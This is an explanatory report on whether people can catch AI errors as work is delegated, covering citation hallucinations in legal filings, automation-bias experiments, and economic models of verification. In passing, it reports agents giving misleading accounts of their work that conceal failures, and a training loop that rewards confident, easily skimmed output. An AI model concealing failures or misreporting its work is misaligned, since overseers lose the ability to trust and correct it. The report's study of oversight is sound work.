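# Who can catch the errors of AI systems as more work is delegated to them

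## What checking an AI's work involves, and who might be able to do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring what AI systems produce and stepping in when something is wrong. It matters more as people hand over whole pieces of work, such as a legal brief, a software change or the first reading of a medical scan. Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task while a person stays responsible for the result. Verification means checking whether the output is correct before anyone uses it. As people delegate more, they spend less time doing tasks and more time verifying the results, and someone who was good at a task will not necessarily be good at catching an AI system's mistakes in it.

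Many people are now in this position, though it is hard to say how many. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. These figures count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a lawyer who has one draft a motion, so they are only a loose guide to how much work people delegate.

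### A court filing with invented citations

The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has more than 900 lawyers, and OpenAI is among its clients. On 9 April 2026, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, it filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a conglomerate in bankruptcy proceedings. The motion looked like competent legal work, but some of its citations were hallucinations, meaning material that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. The firm listed roughly 40 corrections, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026). The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases, and some were ordinary human mistakes.

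The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, the partner who apologised to the judge on 18 April, wrote that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represent other parties in the case, found the errors.

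Outsiders also caught the mistakes in two consulting reports. Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of a 440,000 Australian dollar fee after Chris Rudge, a university researcher in health and welfare law, pointed out problems in a report for the Australian government. The problems included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist (Newsday, 2025). KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI after several of the organisations it described objected that the claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In all three cases, the people who caught the errors had special knowledge or a strong reason to look. Internal checks may catch other errors, but an error that a firm catches before publication does not make the news.

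### What an overseer needs

A check can fail for several different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An overseer may lack the knowledge to recognise an error. The first error Rudge caught was a book that the Deloitte report attributed to a professor of constitutional law. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside the professor's field. Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue* quotes him telling reporters that he knew "instantaneously" that something was off. A civil servant with no background in the field would have taken it for a normal reference.

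An overseer who knows enough to catch an AI's errors may still not be inclined to look for them. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely because it usually works. Psychologists studied it in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. One countermeasure, cognitive forcing, requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

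Checking also requires time and evidence. In a Delaware federal case, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief containing legal authorities that an AI tool had invented. The judge fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Receiving the brief so late left that lawyer little chance to use their legal knowledge to check it.

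Finally, the overseer must be willing and authorised to override the AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that an organisation ignores by default. Even an overseer with formal authority may be reluctant to use it if their bonus depends on how many outputs go through.

These four requirements overlap with other researchers' lists. Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility to propose four conditions, which are causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough about the risk and the remedy), self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor of self-driving vehicles who wants to do the job well, but whose mind wanders because nothing ever happens, would fail the self-control condition. They leave competence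 out of the definition because, in their view, it only makes the other conditions more likely to be met. But knowledge has to be a separate requirement when the question is who can do the checking.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring from intervening. To monitor, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A radiologist could have the right scan on the screen and see the shadow, for example, but mistake it for something harmless. To intervene, the overseer needs permission, skill and willingness, as well as an intervention that is feasible at that moment and has tolerable drawbacks.

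An overseer must meet all four requirements at once to catch an error, so small weaknesses compound. If each requirement is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer catches about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). Training that perfects the overseer's knowledge but improves nothing else raises this to only 73%.

It helps to have a separate term for the part that belongs to the person. Verification ability is how likely a person is to detect an AI error for a given amount of checking effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a mathematical model of workers who decide what to hand over, offer one common way to write it:

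chance of detecting an error = 1 − e^(−αs)

Here s is the worker's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the worker's ability. Each extra bit of effort raises the catch rate by less than the one before. At full effort, a worker with α = 2 catches 86% of errors and a worker with α = 0.5 catches 39%. Even an able worker catches none without effort, so a low catch rate alone does not prove a lack of ability.

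### Why overall accuracy can hide missed errors

Organisations usually track how often the final result is right. That number combines cases where the AI was right and the person left its answer alone with cases where the AI was wrong and the person fixed it. The error-catch rate is the share of cases with a wrong AI output in which the person ends up with the right answer.

The figures below are made up. They describe one reviewer who handles 100 cases with an older AI system and, some years later, 100 cases with a better one.

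| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| AI output right | 80 | 90 |
| Reviewer ends up right in these cases | 76 | 88 |
| AI output wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewer ends up right in these cases | 14 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Error-catch rate | 70% | 20% |

The reviewer fixed most of the AI's errors with the older system but fixes almost none with the better one, so the number of wrong answers accepted, which is called overreliance, has risen from 6 to 8. The reviewer also rejects some correct answers, which is called underreliance, but this has fallen from 4 cases to 2. The mistakes total 10 with either system, so a manager who looks only at overall accuracy would see no change.

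The better system scores 90% both alone and with the reviewer. So there is no complementarity, which is when people and AI together do better than either does alone. The reviewer may still be useful for other reasons, such as legal accountability.

The loss would become visible if the work changed. If the AI were wrong in 40 of 100 cases of an unfamiliar type, the reviewer would still get about 85 right with the earlier habits, but about 67 with the later ones.

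However, a catch rate may fall only because a better system makes fewer easy mistakes and the errors that remain are harder to spot. Researchers or auditors cannot tell which explanation is correct by observing ordinary work, but they can help settle the question by planting errors of known difficulty in AI output and seeing who notices. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend routinely testing overseers this way and giving those who miss too many errors a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also point out that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

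### When checking is easier than doing the work

Whether a shortage of good checkers matters depends partly on how hard the checking is. For some tasks, checking is far easier than doing the work. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running a piece of code, passing a mathematical proof to a proof assistant (a program that checks each step), and clicking a link to see whether the page exists. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing test cases. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei, 2025) describes how a programming site can use such tests to judge a solution quickly. However, code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought of.

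A checker can confirm in seconds that a cited court decision exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief and had not verified the citations. After the other side complained of fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

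For an open-ended diagnosis, checking can be as hard as doing the work from scratch. Suppose an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on brain scans. If it marks a spot, the radiologist can look at that spot. If the mark is wrong and the radiologist accepts it, that is a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation from an automated system. If the tool marks nothing, the radiologist can be sure it missed nothing only by reading the entire scan, which is the job the tool was supposed to shorten. Missing a bleed in this case is an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. An overseer who checks only what the AI flags will not catch omission errors.

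AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, are also hard to check because they produce so much to review. The user of a coding agent may face many plans, commands and file changes, along with repeated requests for approval. Each step might be easy to check on its own, but checking several hundred in an afternoon is hard. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking yes but stop paying attention to what they are approving.

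### Human judgement in training

Mistaken approval can also affect the AI system itself, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A rater who approves a wrong answer because it reads well is therefore rewarding an error. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a loop in which tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals produces more such summaries, and oversight becomes even harder. They describe a possible mechanism and do not measure how often it occurs, but it seems plausible wherever developers treat approval as proof of quality.

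Scalable oversight is the research field that studies methods meant to keep human supervision effective when AI output is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. In one proposed method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that people want AI's help most in areas where human judgement is weak, yet they need human judgement to know whether the help is any good.

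Deference makes this worse, though it is often reasonable. Suppose an AI answers two-choice questions correctly three times out of four. A judge who knows nothing about the subject would score 50% by guessing and 75% by always agreeing with the AI. Agreeing is the better policy for that judge, but it catches none of the AI's errors.

### What would count as concentration

There are at least three rival expectations about who will be able to catch AI errors.

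Benefiting from AI is different from being able to catch its errors, and evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other. On the optimistic view, AI should narrow the skill gap between beginners and experts, because beginners can call on much of what experts know. This is easiest to believe about the quality of finished work. It applies to error-catching only if the AI also helps beginners find the AI's own mistakes, and a beginner who relies on a system for knowledge is badly placed to notice when that knowledge is wrong.

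Huang and colleagues expect AI to benefit mainly those who can already judge its output. In their model, the gap between workers who verify well and those who verify poorly widens even though nobody is lazy or biased. Workers who verify well become more valuable to their employer, while those who verify poorly may sensibly decide to delegate and skip the checks.

A more pessimistic view is that nobody, including experts, monitors a reliable system well. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse after automation takes over the task, would then reduce any advantage experts started with.

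These views imply different patterns in error-catch rates. If levelling is right, the rates should move closer together as weaker checkers improve. If AI helps people with good judgement most, the rates should spread apart. If the gloomy view is right, the rates should fall for everyone and the spread might also narrow, so a narrower spread alone would not show that checking had improved.

Oversight capacity is concentrated when a small share of people catches a large share of the AI errors that are caught. An average catch rate can't reveal this. Suppose ten reviewers each see ten AI errors and together catch half of them. Each reviewer might catch five, or five reviewers might catch nine each while the other five catch one each. In the second case, half the reviewers make 90% of the catches, and losing even two of them could mean that many more errors are missed. Experts have always been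 better than novices at spotting mistakes, so a gap at one point in time is weak evidence that concentration is increasing. Better evidence would be a gap between individuals' catch rates that widens over time or with AI use, or a fall in the number of people who carry out effective checks.

The number of people who check AI's work can fall because an organization limits who may approve it, as well as because people lose the ability to check it. Fortune (2026) reported that after outages at Amazon's online store, a senior vice president proposed requiring approval from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule would let fewer people give final approval, but it would not show that junior engineers would have missed the faults. Showing that would require testing both groups on the same errors.

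## What research on earlier automation found about inattentive supervisors

Automation turned people in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits into supervisors of machines decades before chatbots did the same in offices. Researchers who studied those workplaces could make a machine fail at a chosen moment and record who noticed, which is hard to do when the work being checked is a legal brief. Their experiments mostly examined whether supervisors looked, but the paper that set the agenda was equally concerned with whether they would still understand what they saw.

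### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process control, describes designers who think human operators are unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need to take over. Controlling a process by hand depends on fine timing, which deteriorates without use. A once-expert operator who has only been watching may therefore make the process oscillate around its target, and then be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes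 before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has no time for that. Yet operators of automated plants have to take over in abnormal cases, which need more skill than average.

Bainbridge thought that part of monitoring an automated system was impossible for people. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A computer may also weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. That judgement is a poor check if the plant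 installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

She also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of their first supervisors, who had once run the plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. If that is right, any newly automated trade will look safer in its first years than it is. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

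Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift and use simulators to practice general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

This argument is five pages long and supported by scattered studies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment using case studies, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

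### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the varying one.

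When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the machine's reliability was constant. This narrows Bainbridge's claim, because people could watch a machine well over sessions of this length if they had nothing else to do. Most people who check AI output at work have other tasks too.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a larger experiment that separated omission errors from commission errors. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target, reported points on a map and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

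The table gives average numbers of correct responses. Some entries follow from Skitka's averages by subtraction.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall but caught only about 47% of errors, on events that students without it almost never got wrong. The scoring was generous, since any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event. But Skitka scored both groups the same way on those events, so the generous scoring doesn't explain the gap between them.

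The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so telling users an AI tool's true error rate may not make them check more. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow its wrong instructions more often (a correlation of 0.66).

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help either. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick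 reported the same pattern in a journal article. Omissions may be harder to train away because a wrong instruction at least gives the person something to check.

Skitka tested whether the students had looked at the gauges and discounted them or had not looked, using written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed and participants could see how reliable each was. The bias disappeared, and people tended to follow the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had cut their search short. This is fairly good news for designers, because they can show people evidence more easily than they can change what people believe. However, real overseers seldom get a reliability figure for each source.

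Findings from students working for course credit may not apply to pilots, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights with similar traps. The pilots made errors too, and Skitka mentions a companion study in which automation bias persisted in two-pilot crews.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful people feel responsible. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so an organisation that asks its reviewers afterwards whether they checked could get sincere but wrong answers.

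### The attentional account

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them, and the automated one usually goes well without help, so attention moves to the others. Each uneventful stretch makes the next check seem less worthwhile. When the automation finally errs, the person has not looked at the evidence that would reveal the error, or has looked without taking it in. The person then misses the problem if the system was silent, or follows the system's recommendation if it gave one. Noticing a failure draws attention back for a while, which could explain why people stayed alert in the 1993 experiment when the automation's reliability varied.

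Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They write that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The claim about training looks too strong. Skitka's training removed about a third of commission errors, so "cannot eliminate" would fit the evidence better.

Experts and novices who are equally inattentive can still catch different shares of errors. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, inattention lowers effort but not ability. The two workers in the earlier example catch 86% and 39% of errors at full effort, so the abler one makes 69% of their joint catches if both see the same number of errors. If both workers' effort falls to a fifth of that level, they catch 33% and 10%, and the abler worker's share rises to 78%. On this model, equal complacency would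 reduce the number of errors caught and make oversight depend more on the abler worker.

### What happens when errors become rare

People searching for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it than people searching for something common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Naito (2026) applies this effect to AI in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that have to review large amounts of AI-written material. When errors are rare, Naito argues, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

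Suppose, for example, that a reviewer handles 1,000 AI outputs. A slightly odd feature, such as an unexpected date, appears in 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, and checking it always shows whether the output is wrong.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that look off | 80 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that look off | 90 | 99 |
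| Chance that an output that looks off is wrong | 47% | 7% |
| Share of suspicions the reviewer follows up | all | half |
| Errors caught | 80 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 6 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 60% |

Nearly half of the reviewer's suspicions are justified with the weaker system, compared with about 1 in 14 with the better one. A reviewer who learns from experience that most suspicions about the better system are false alarms will start dismissing some of them. The example assumes that the reviewer dismisses half, but the actual share would have to be measured for any real group of reviewers.

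The reviewer still misses fewer errors with the better system, 6 instead of 20, but this is only a 70% drop, while the AI's errors fell by 90%. The gain can disappear if the system's success leads people to use it more. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the error rate and d the chance of detecting an error. With ten times as many outputs and the same habits, the reviewer would miss 60 errors.

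One possible remedy is to plant extra errors so that errors become common again. Bainbridge thought a similar idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a 1980 report of a system that performed worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Auditors might avoid some of that distrust by revealing each planted error right after the check, but reviewers would still spend time on outputs that nobody needs.

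### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A medical system might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump itself. Researchers say the degree of automation (DOA) rises as a system takes on later stages of a task like this, or leaves less to the person at any one stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

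The idea rests on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 18 experiments. Higher degrees of automation correlated with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and with worse performance when people had to resume the task themselves (−0.34). Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a failure. The harm seemed most likely when a system selected actions as well as analysing information. If this also holds for AI systems, a tool that shows a loan officer the evidence should be safer than one that recommends refusing the loan.

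In the failures studied, the automation broke down completely and people then did the job by hand. An AI system that gives a wrong answer in its usual tone keeps running, and nobody has to take over unless someone notices the error. The meta-analysis also found that people using more automated systems knew less about what was going on (−0.29), which is probably more relevant to catching errors.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off exists. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures limit what the result can show. In response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple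 ones, so researchers should not expect general models to predict performance in a control room.

Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, especially when expert participants are scarce. But the objection is worth taking seriously, because students at a PC lack the procedures, colleagues and years of training that control-room operators have. If these operators really do avoid the penalty, people can supervise automation well, though this may depend on conditions that few workplaces provide.

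Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of partially automated driving in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because the individual studies conflicted. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. Workload and glances are only indirect signs of whether a driver would catch the car's mistake.

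### Whether looking away is a mistake

Someone who ignores a reliable machine to do something useful may be using attention well. Even an ideal supervisor with limited time would miss some failures, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. To show that people monitor too little, a researcher must first establish how much monitoring would be right, which depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm a miss does and what else the person could be doing. Economists' models of rational neglect also start from the idea that ignoring something can be a good use of limited attention.

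By Skitka's figures, students with the aid got about 11 more of the ordinary events right than students without it, and about 6 fewer of the events where the aid failed. On this rough measure, the aid was worth having if every event matters equally, but the students would have done better without it if missing one of the aid's failures is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as missing an ordinary event. That ratio could easily be far higher in a cockpit or a hospital.

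That calculation is about having the aid, and the students could in principle have used it and still checked the gauges. Any attention they saved by not checking had no visible benefit. Students with the aid did no better than those without it on the tracking task, which needed the most continuous attention, and they rated the work as equally hard. In this experiment, at least, looking away from the gauges seems to have been partly a mistake.

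*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that specialists treat variation in how people perform as a liability to remove or control, even though their own solutions depend on it. Experiments with staged failures are open to this criticism because they count the faults that people overlook but provide little information about the times when operators improvise well in situations that no designer foresaw.

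### From gauges to fluent text

The students Skitka tested had gauges that were always right and took a second to read. Someone reviewing an AI-written market analysis has nothing comparable to check it against. Naito points out that a person reading a thermometer knows in advance that the reading is a temperature and what to compare it with. A reviewer of generated text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different kind of check. The cockpit experiments don't show whether this extra work would make people attend more closely than they would to a gauge or give up sooner.

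Another difference is that older control systems often gave some sign of trouble, such as an erratic needle, while language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Naito notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. Mitchell and colleagues cite newer studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. They also describe experienced programmers who trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are familiar commission errors, which suggests that the older findings carry over. But relying on surface signs is not quite the same as losing attention out of boredom, and reminding people to concentrate may do little to reduce that reliance.

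AI systems can also explain themselves, but their explanations don't always help people catch errors. Teaching slides from NASA state that transparency can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail, because it keeps people aware of what is happening. Naito reports that attempts to reduce automation bias with explanations have often failed. Both can be true, because "explanation" covers different things. A display of the pressure in a pipe gives the operator evidence about the pipe, whereas a language model's justification of its answer comes from the same source as the answer and may contain the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures.

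Skitka's scenarios suggest that people weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when they can see it. It might therefore help to show reviewers of a legal brief the cited passage from the court's own records beside the sentence that relies on it. This would help less with a business strategy or a diagnosis, where a reviewer may have no independent record to compare with the AI's answer.

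## Economic models of who delegates and who checks

In Skitka's experiment, the researcher decided which students used the automated aid, but employees often decide for themselves whether to use AI. They may also gain little by catching an error that mainly hurts their employer. Economists model what such a person would do after weighing the pros and cons. The basic models leave out boredom and misplaced trust, so a worker in them stops checking only because of incentives.

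### One worker and one task

Huang and colleagues model a worker who makes two choices, each between 0 and 1. The first, d, is the probability of handing the task to an AI system, and the second, s, is the effort spent checking the result. A worker who detects an error redoes the task by hand. The probability of a correct result is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Here p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right on their own, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker detects an AI error. The three terms cover tasks the worker does correctly by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker detects and corrects. The last term includes p_w because a worker who detects an error can still get the task wrong when redoing it.

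Doing the task by hand costs C_w. Delegating it has an expected cost of

C_v(s) + C_a + φ(s)·(1 − p_a)·C_w

where C_v(s) is the cost of checking, C_a the cost of running the AI, and the last term the cost of redoing the task after detecting an error. The total cost is the average of these two figures, with weight 1 − d on manual work and d on delegation. The worker and the institution then value the outcome differently:

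worker's utility = b_W·p − ℓ_W·(1 − p) − cost

institution's utility = b_I·p − ℓ_I·(1 − p) − ξ·cost

The b terms are gains from a correct result and the ℓ terms are losses from a wrong one. The institution bears only a fraction ξ of the worker's cost, for example through pay, and Huang and colleagues assume that it values accuracy more, relative to that cost, than the worker does. The worker chooses d and s in their own interest. "Worker quality" in the paper means the institution's utility after that choice, so it includes costs as well as accuracy.

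In the model, workers differ in verification ability (α) and execution efficiency (β). Manual work takes less effort for workers with higher β, but it is no more accurate. Checking never leads anyone to reject a correct answer, so the model includes overreliance but not underreliance.

### Why delegation is all or nothing

For any fixed level of checking, the worker's utility is a straight line in d:

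worker's utility = g + f(s)·d

Here g is the payoff from manual work and f(s) is what the worker gains by delegating with checking effort s. If f(s) is positive, every extra bit of delegation adds the same amount, so the worker delegates everything. If it is negative, the worker delegates nothing. This leaves three patterns of work:

- Manual work, chosen by people who are efficient at the task but poor at checking.
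- Unchecked delegation, chosen by people who are inefficient at the task and poor at checking.
- Checked delegation, chosen by everyone else.

A worker who leaves manual work jumps from no delegation (d = 0) to full delegation (d = 1), and the institution's utility usually jumps too. Moving from unchecked to checked delegation involves no such jump. Workers whose ability rises just past the point where checking becomes worthwhile put almost no effort into it at first, and more as their ability rises further. But if checking requires some initial work before any error becomes visible, such as reading a long file, effort can jump as well.

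The first jump is sharp because the line is straight. When Huang and colleagues added a small cost that grows with the square of d, some workers delegated only part of the time. Mixing easy and difficult tasks also smoothed the boundaries. A manager in a real office might therefore see delegation increase gradually, even if the model is right about the incentives.

### A worked example

In the paper's default example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right at no cost. The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The institution gains 14 from a correct result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. Checking costs s and manual work costs 5(1 − β). The detection formula is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), similar in shape to the exponential one given earlier.

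Consider two workers with execution efficiency 0.6, for whom manual work costs 2. One has verification ability 0.15 and the other has 1.

| | Either worker without AI | Ability 0.15 with AI | Ability 1 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | manual work | unchecked delegation | checked delegation |
| Checking effort | – | 0 | 0.72 |
| AI errors detected | – | 0% | 59% |
| Correct results | 75% | 65% | 80% |
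| Worker's utility | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Institution's utility | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

Both workers are better off with AI, but the institution gains from one worker's use of it and loses from the other's. The weaker checker is behaving sensibly by not checking. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, correcting an error is worth 8.5 to this worker on average, and the first bit of effort detects errors at a rate of 0.3 per unit. Multiplying these gives a return of about 0.89 per unit of effort, which is less than the 1 that the worker gives up.

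Ordering this worker to check everything would raise the institution's utility from 4.9 to about 6.1, which is still below the 6.9 it gets when the worker doesn't use AI. Even at full effort, the worker would detect only 23% of the AI's errors. If workers choose their own effort, the institution breaks even at a verification ability of about 0.38.

### When better checking or better AI makes things worse

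Suppose a worker has execution efficiency 0.75 and is slowly getting better at checking. Until their checking ability reaches about 0.25, they work by hand, and the institution's utility is about 7.1. Just above 0.25, the worker slightly prefers delegating with some checking and switches to it completely. They detect only 22% of the AI's errors, and the institution's utility drops to about 6.2. Further improvement in checking eventually reverses the loss, but a training course that stopped at this point would leave the institution worse off.

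A better AI can also leave the institution worse off. A worker with efficiency 0.8 and verification ability 0.1 prefers manual work when the AI is right 65% of the time, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates without checking, and the institution gets 6.2 because the AI is still worse at the work than the worker.

This loss depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI is at least as accurate and no more costly to use, delegation cannot leave the institution worse off than manual work, so the warning is less relevant to tasks where AI is more accurate than the people using it. But the incentive to check can disappear even on those tasks. The next table changes only the AI's accuracy, keeping the default parameters and an efficiency of 0.6.

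| AI results that are correct | Errors detected by a worker with ability 0.3 | Errors detected by a worker with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 59% |
| 80% | 1% | 46% |
| 90% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

If both workers see the same number of errors, the abler one accounts for about 70% of the errors caught in the first row and 98% in the second. In the last row nobody checks. So on these assumptions, improving AI first concentrates error-catching in the abler worker and then ends it. The institution might not object, because its utility from the abler worker rises from 8.6 in the first row to 12.7 in the last. The outcome would be different if the stakes rose along with the AI's accuracy, as they might if employers gave better systems more important work.

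### Wrong beliefs, time limits and rewards for checking

Huang and colleagues also model workers who misjudge the AI. Workers who overrate it delegate too much. For example, if the worker with efficiency 0.8 and ability 0.1 mistook a 65% system for a 70% one, they would delegate to it, and the institution would get 4.9 instead of 7.2. Underrating the AI leads workers to do more by hand, which prevents some bad delegation but also gives up some gains.

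When time or attention is tightly limited, some people can't do careful manual work and others can't check carefully. In the paper's simulation, such a limit moved some workers from manual work to unchecked delegation. An employer who shortens deadlines because AI has made the work faster could therefore remove the time people need for checking.

If the institution can observe checking, it can pay workers to do it. Huang and colleagues found that a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort made more workers check and reduced the range of workers for whom AI lowered quality. But the effect is small for the weaker checker in the first example, who would then detect about 5% of errors. The institution's utility would rise from 4.9 to about 5.2 after paying the reward. Real effort is also difficult to observe. Bainbridge noted that operators wrote down readings without taking them in.

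### An exercise with radiology data

Huang and colleagues illustrated how an institution might estimate the model's parameters, using one clinician's results from Collab-CXR, a dataset in which 33 clinicians read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. A reading counted as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician's success rate was 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 36.8%. They used these figures, the time taken and the exponential formula to infer that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors and had a verification ability of 0.108.

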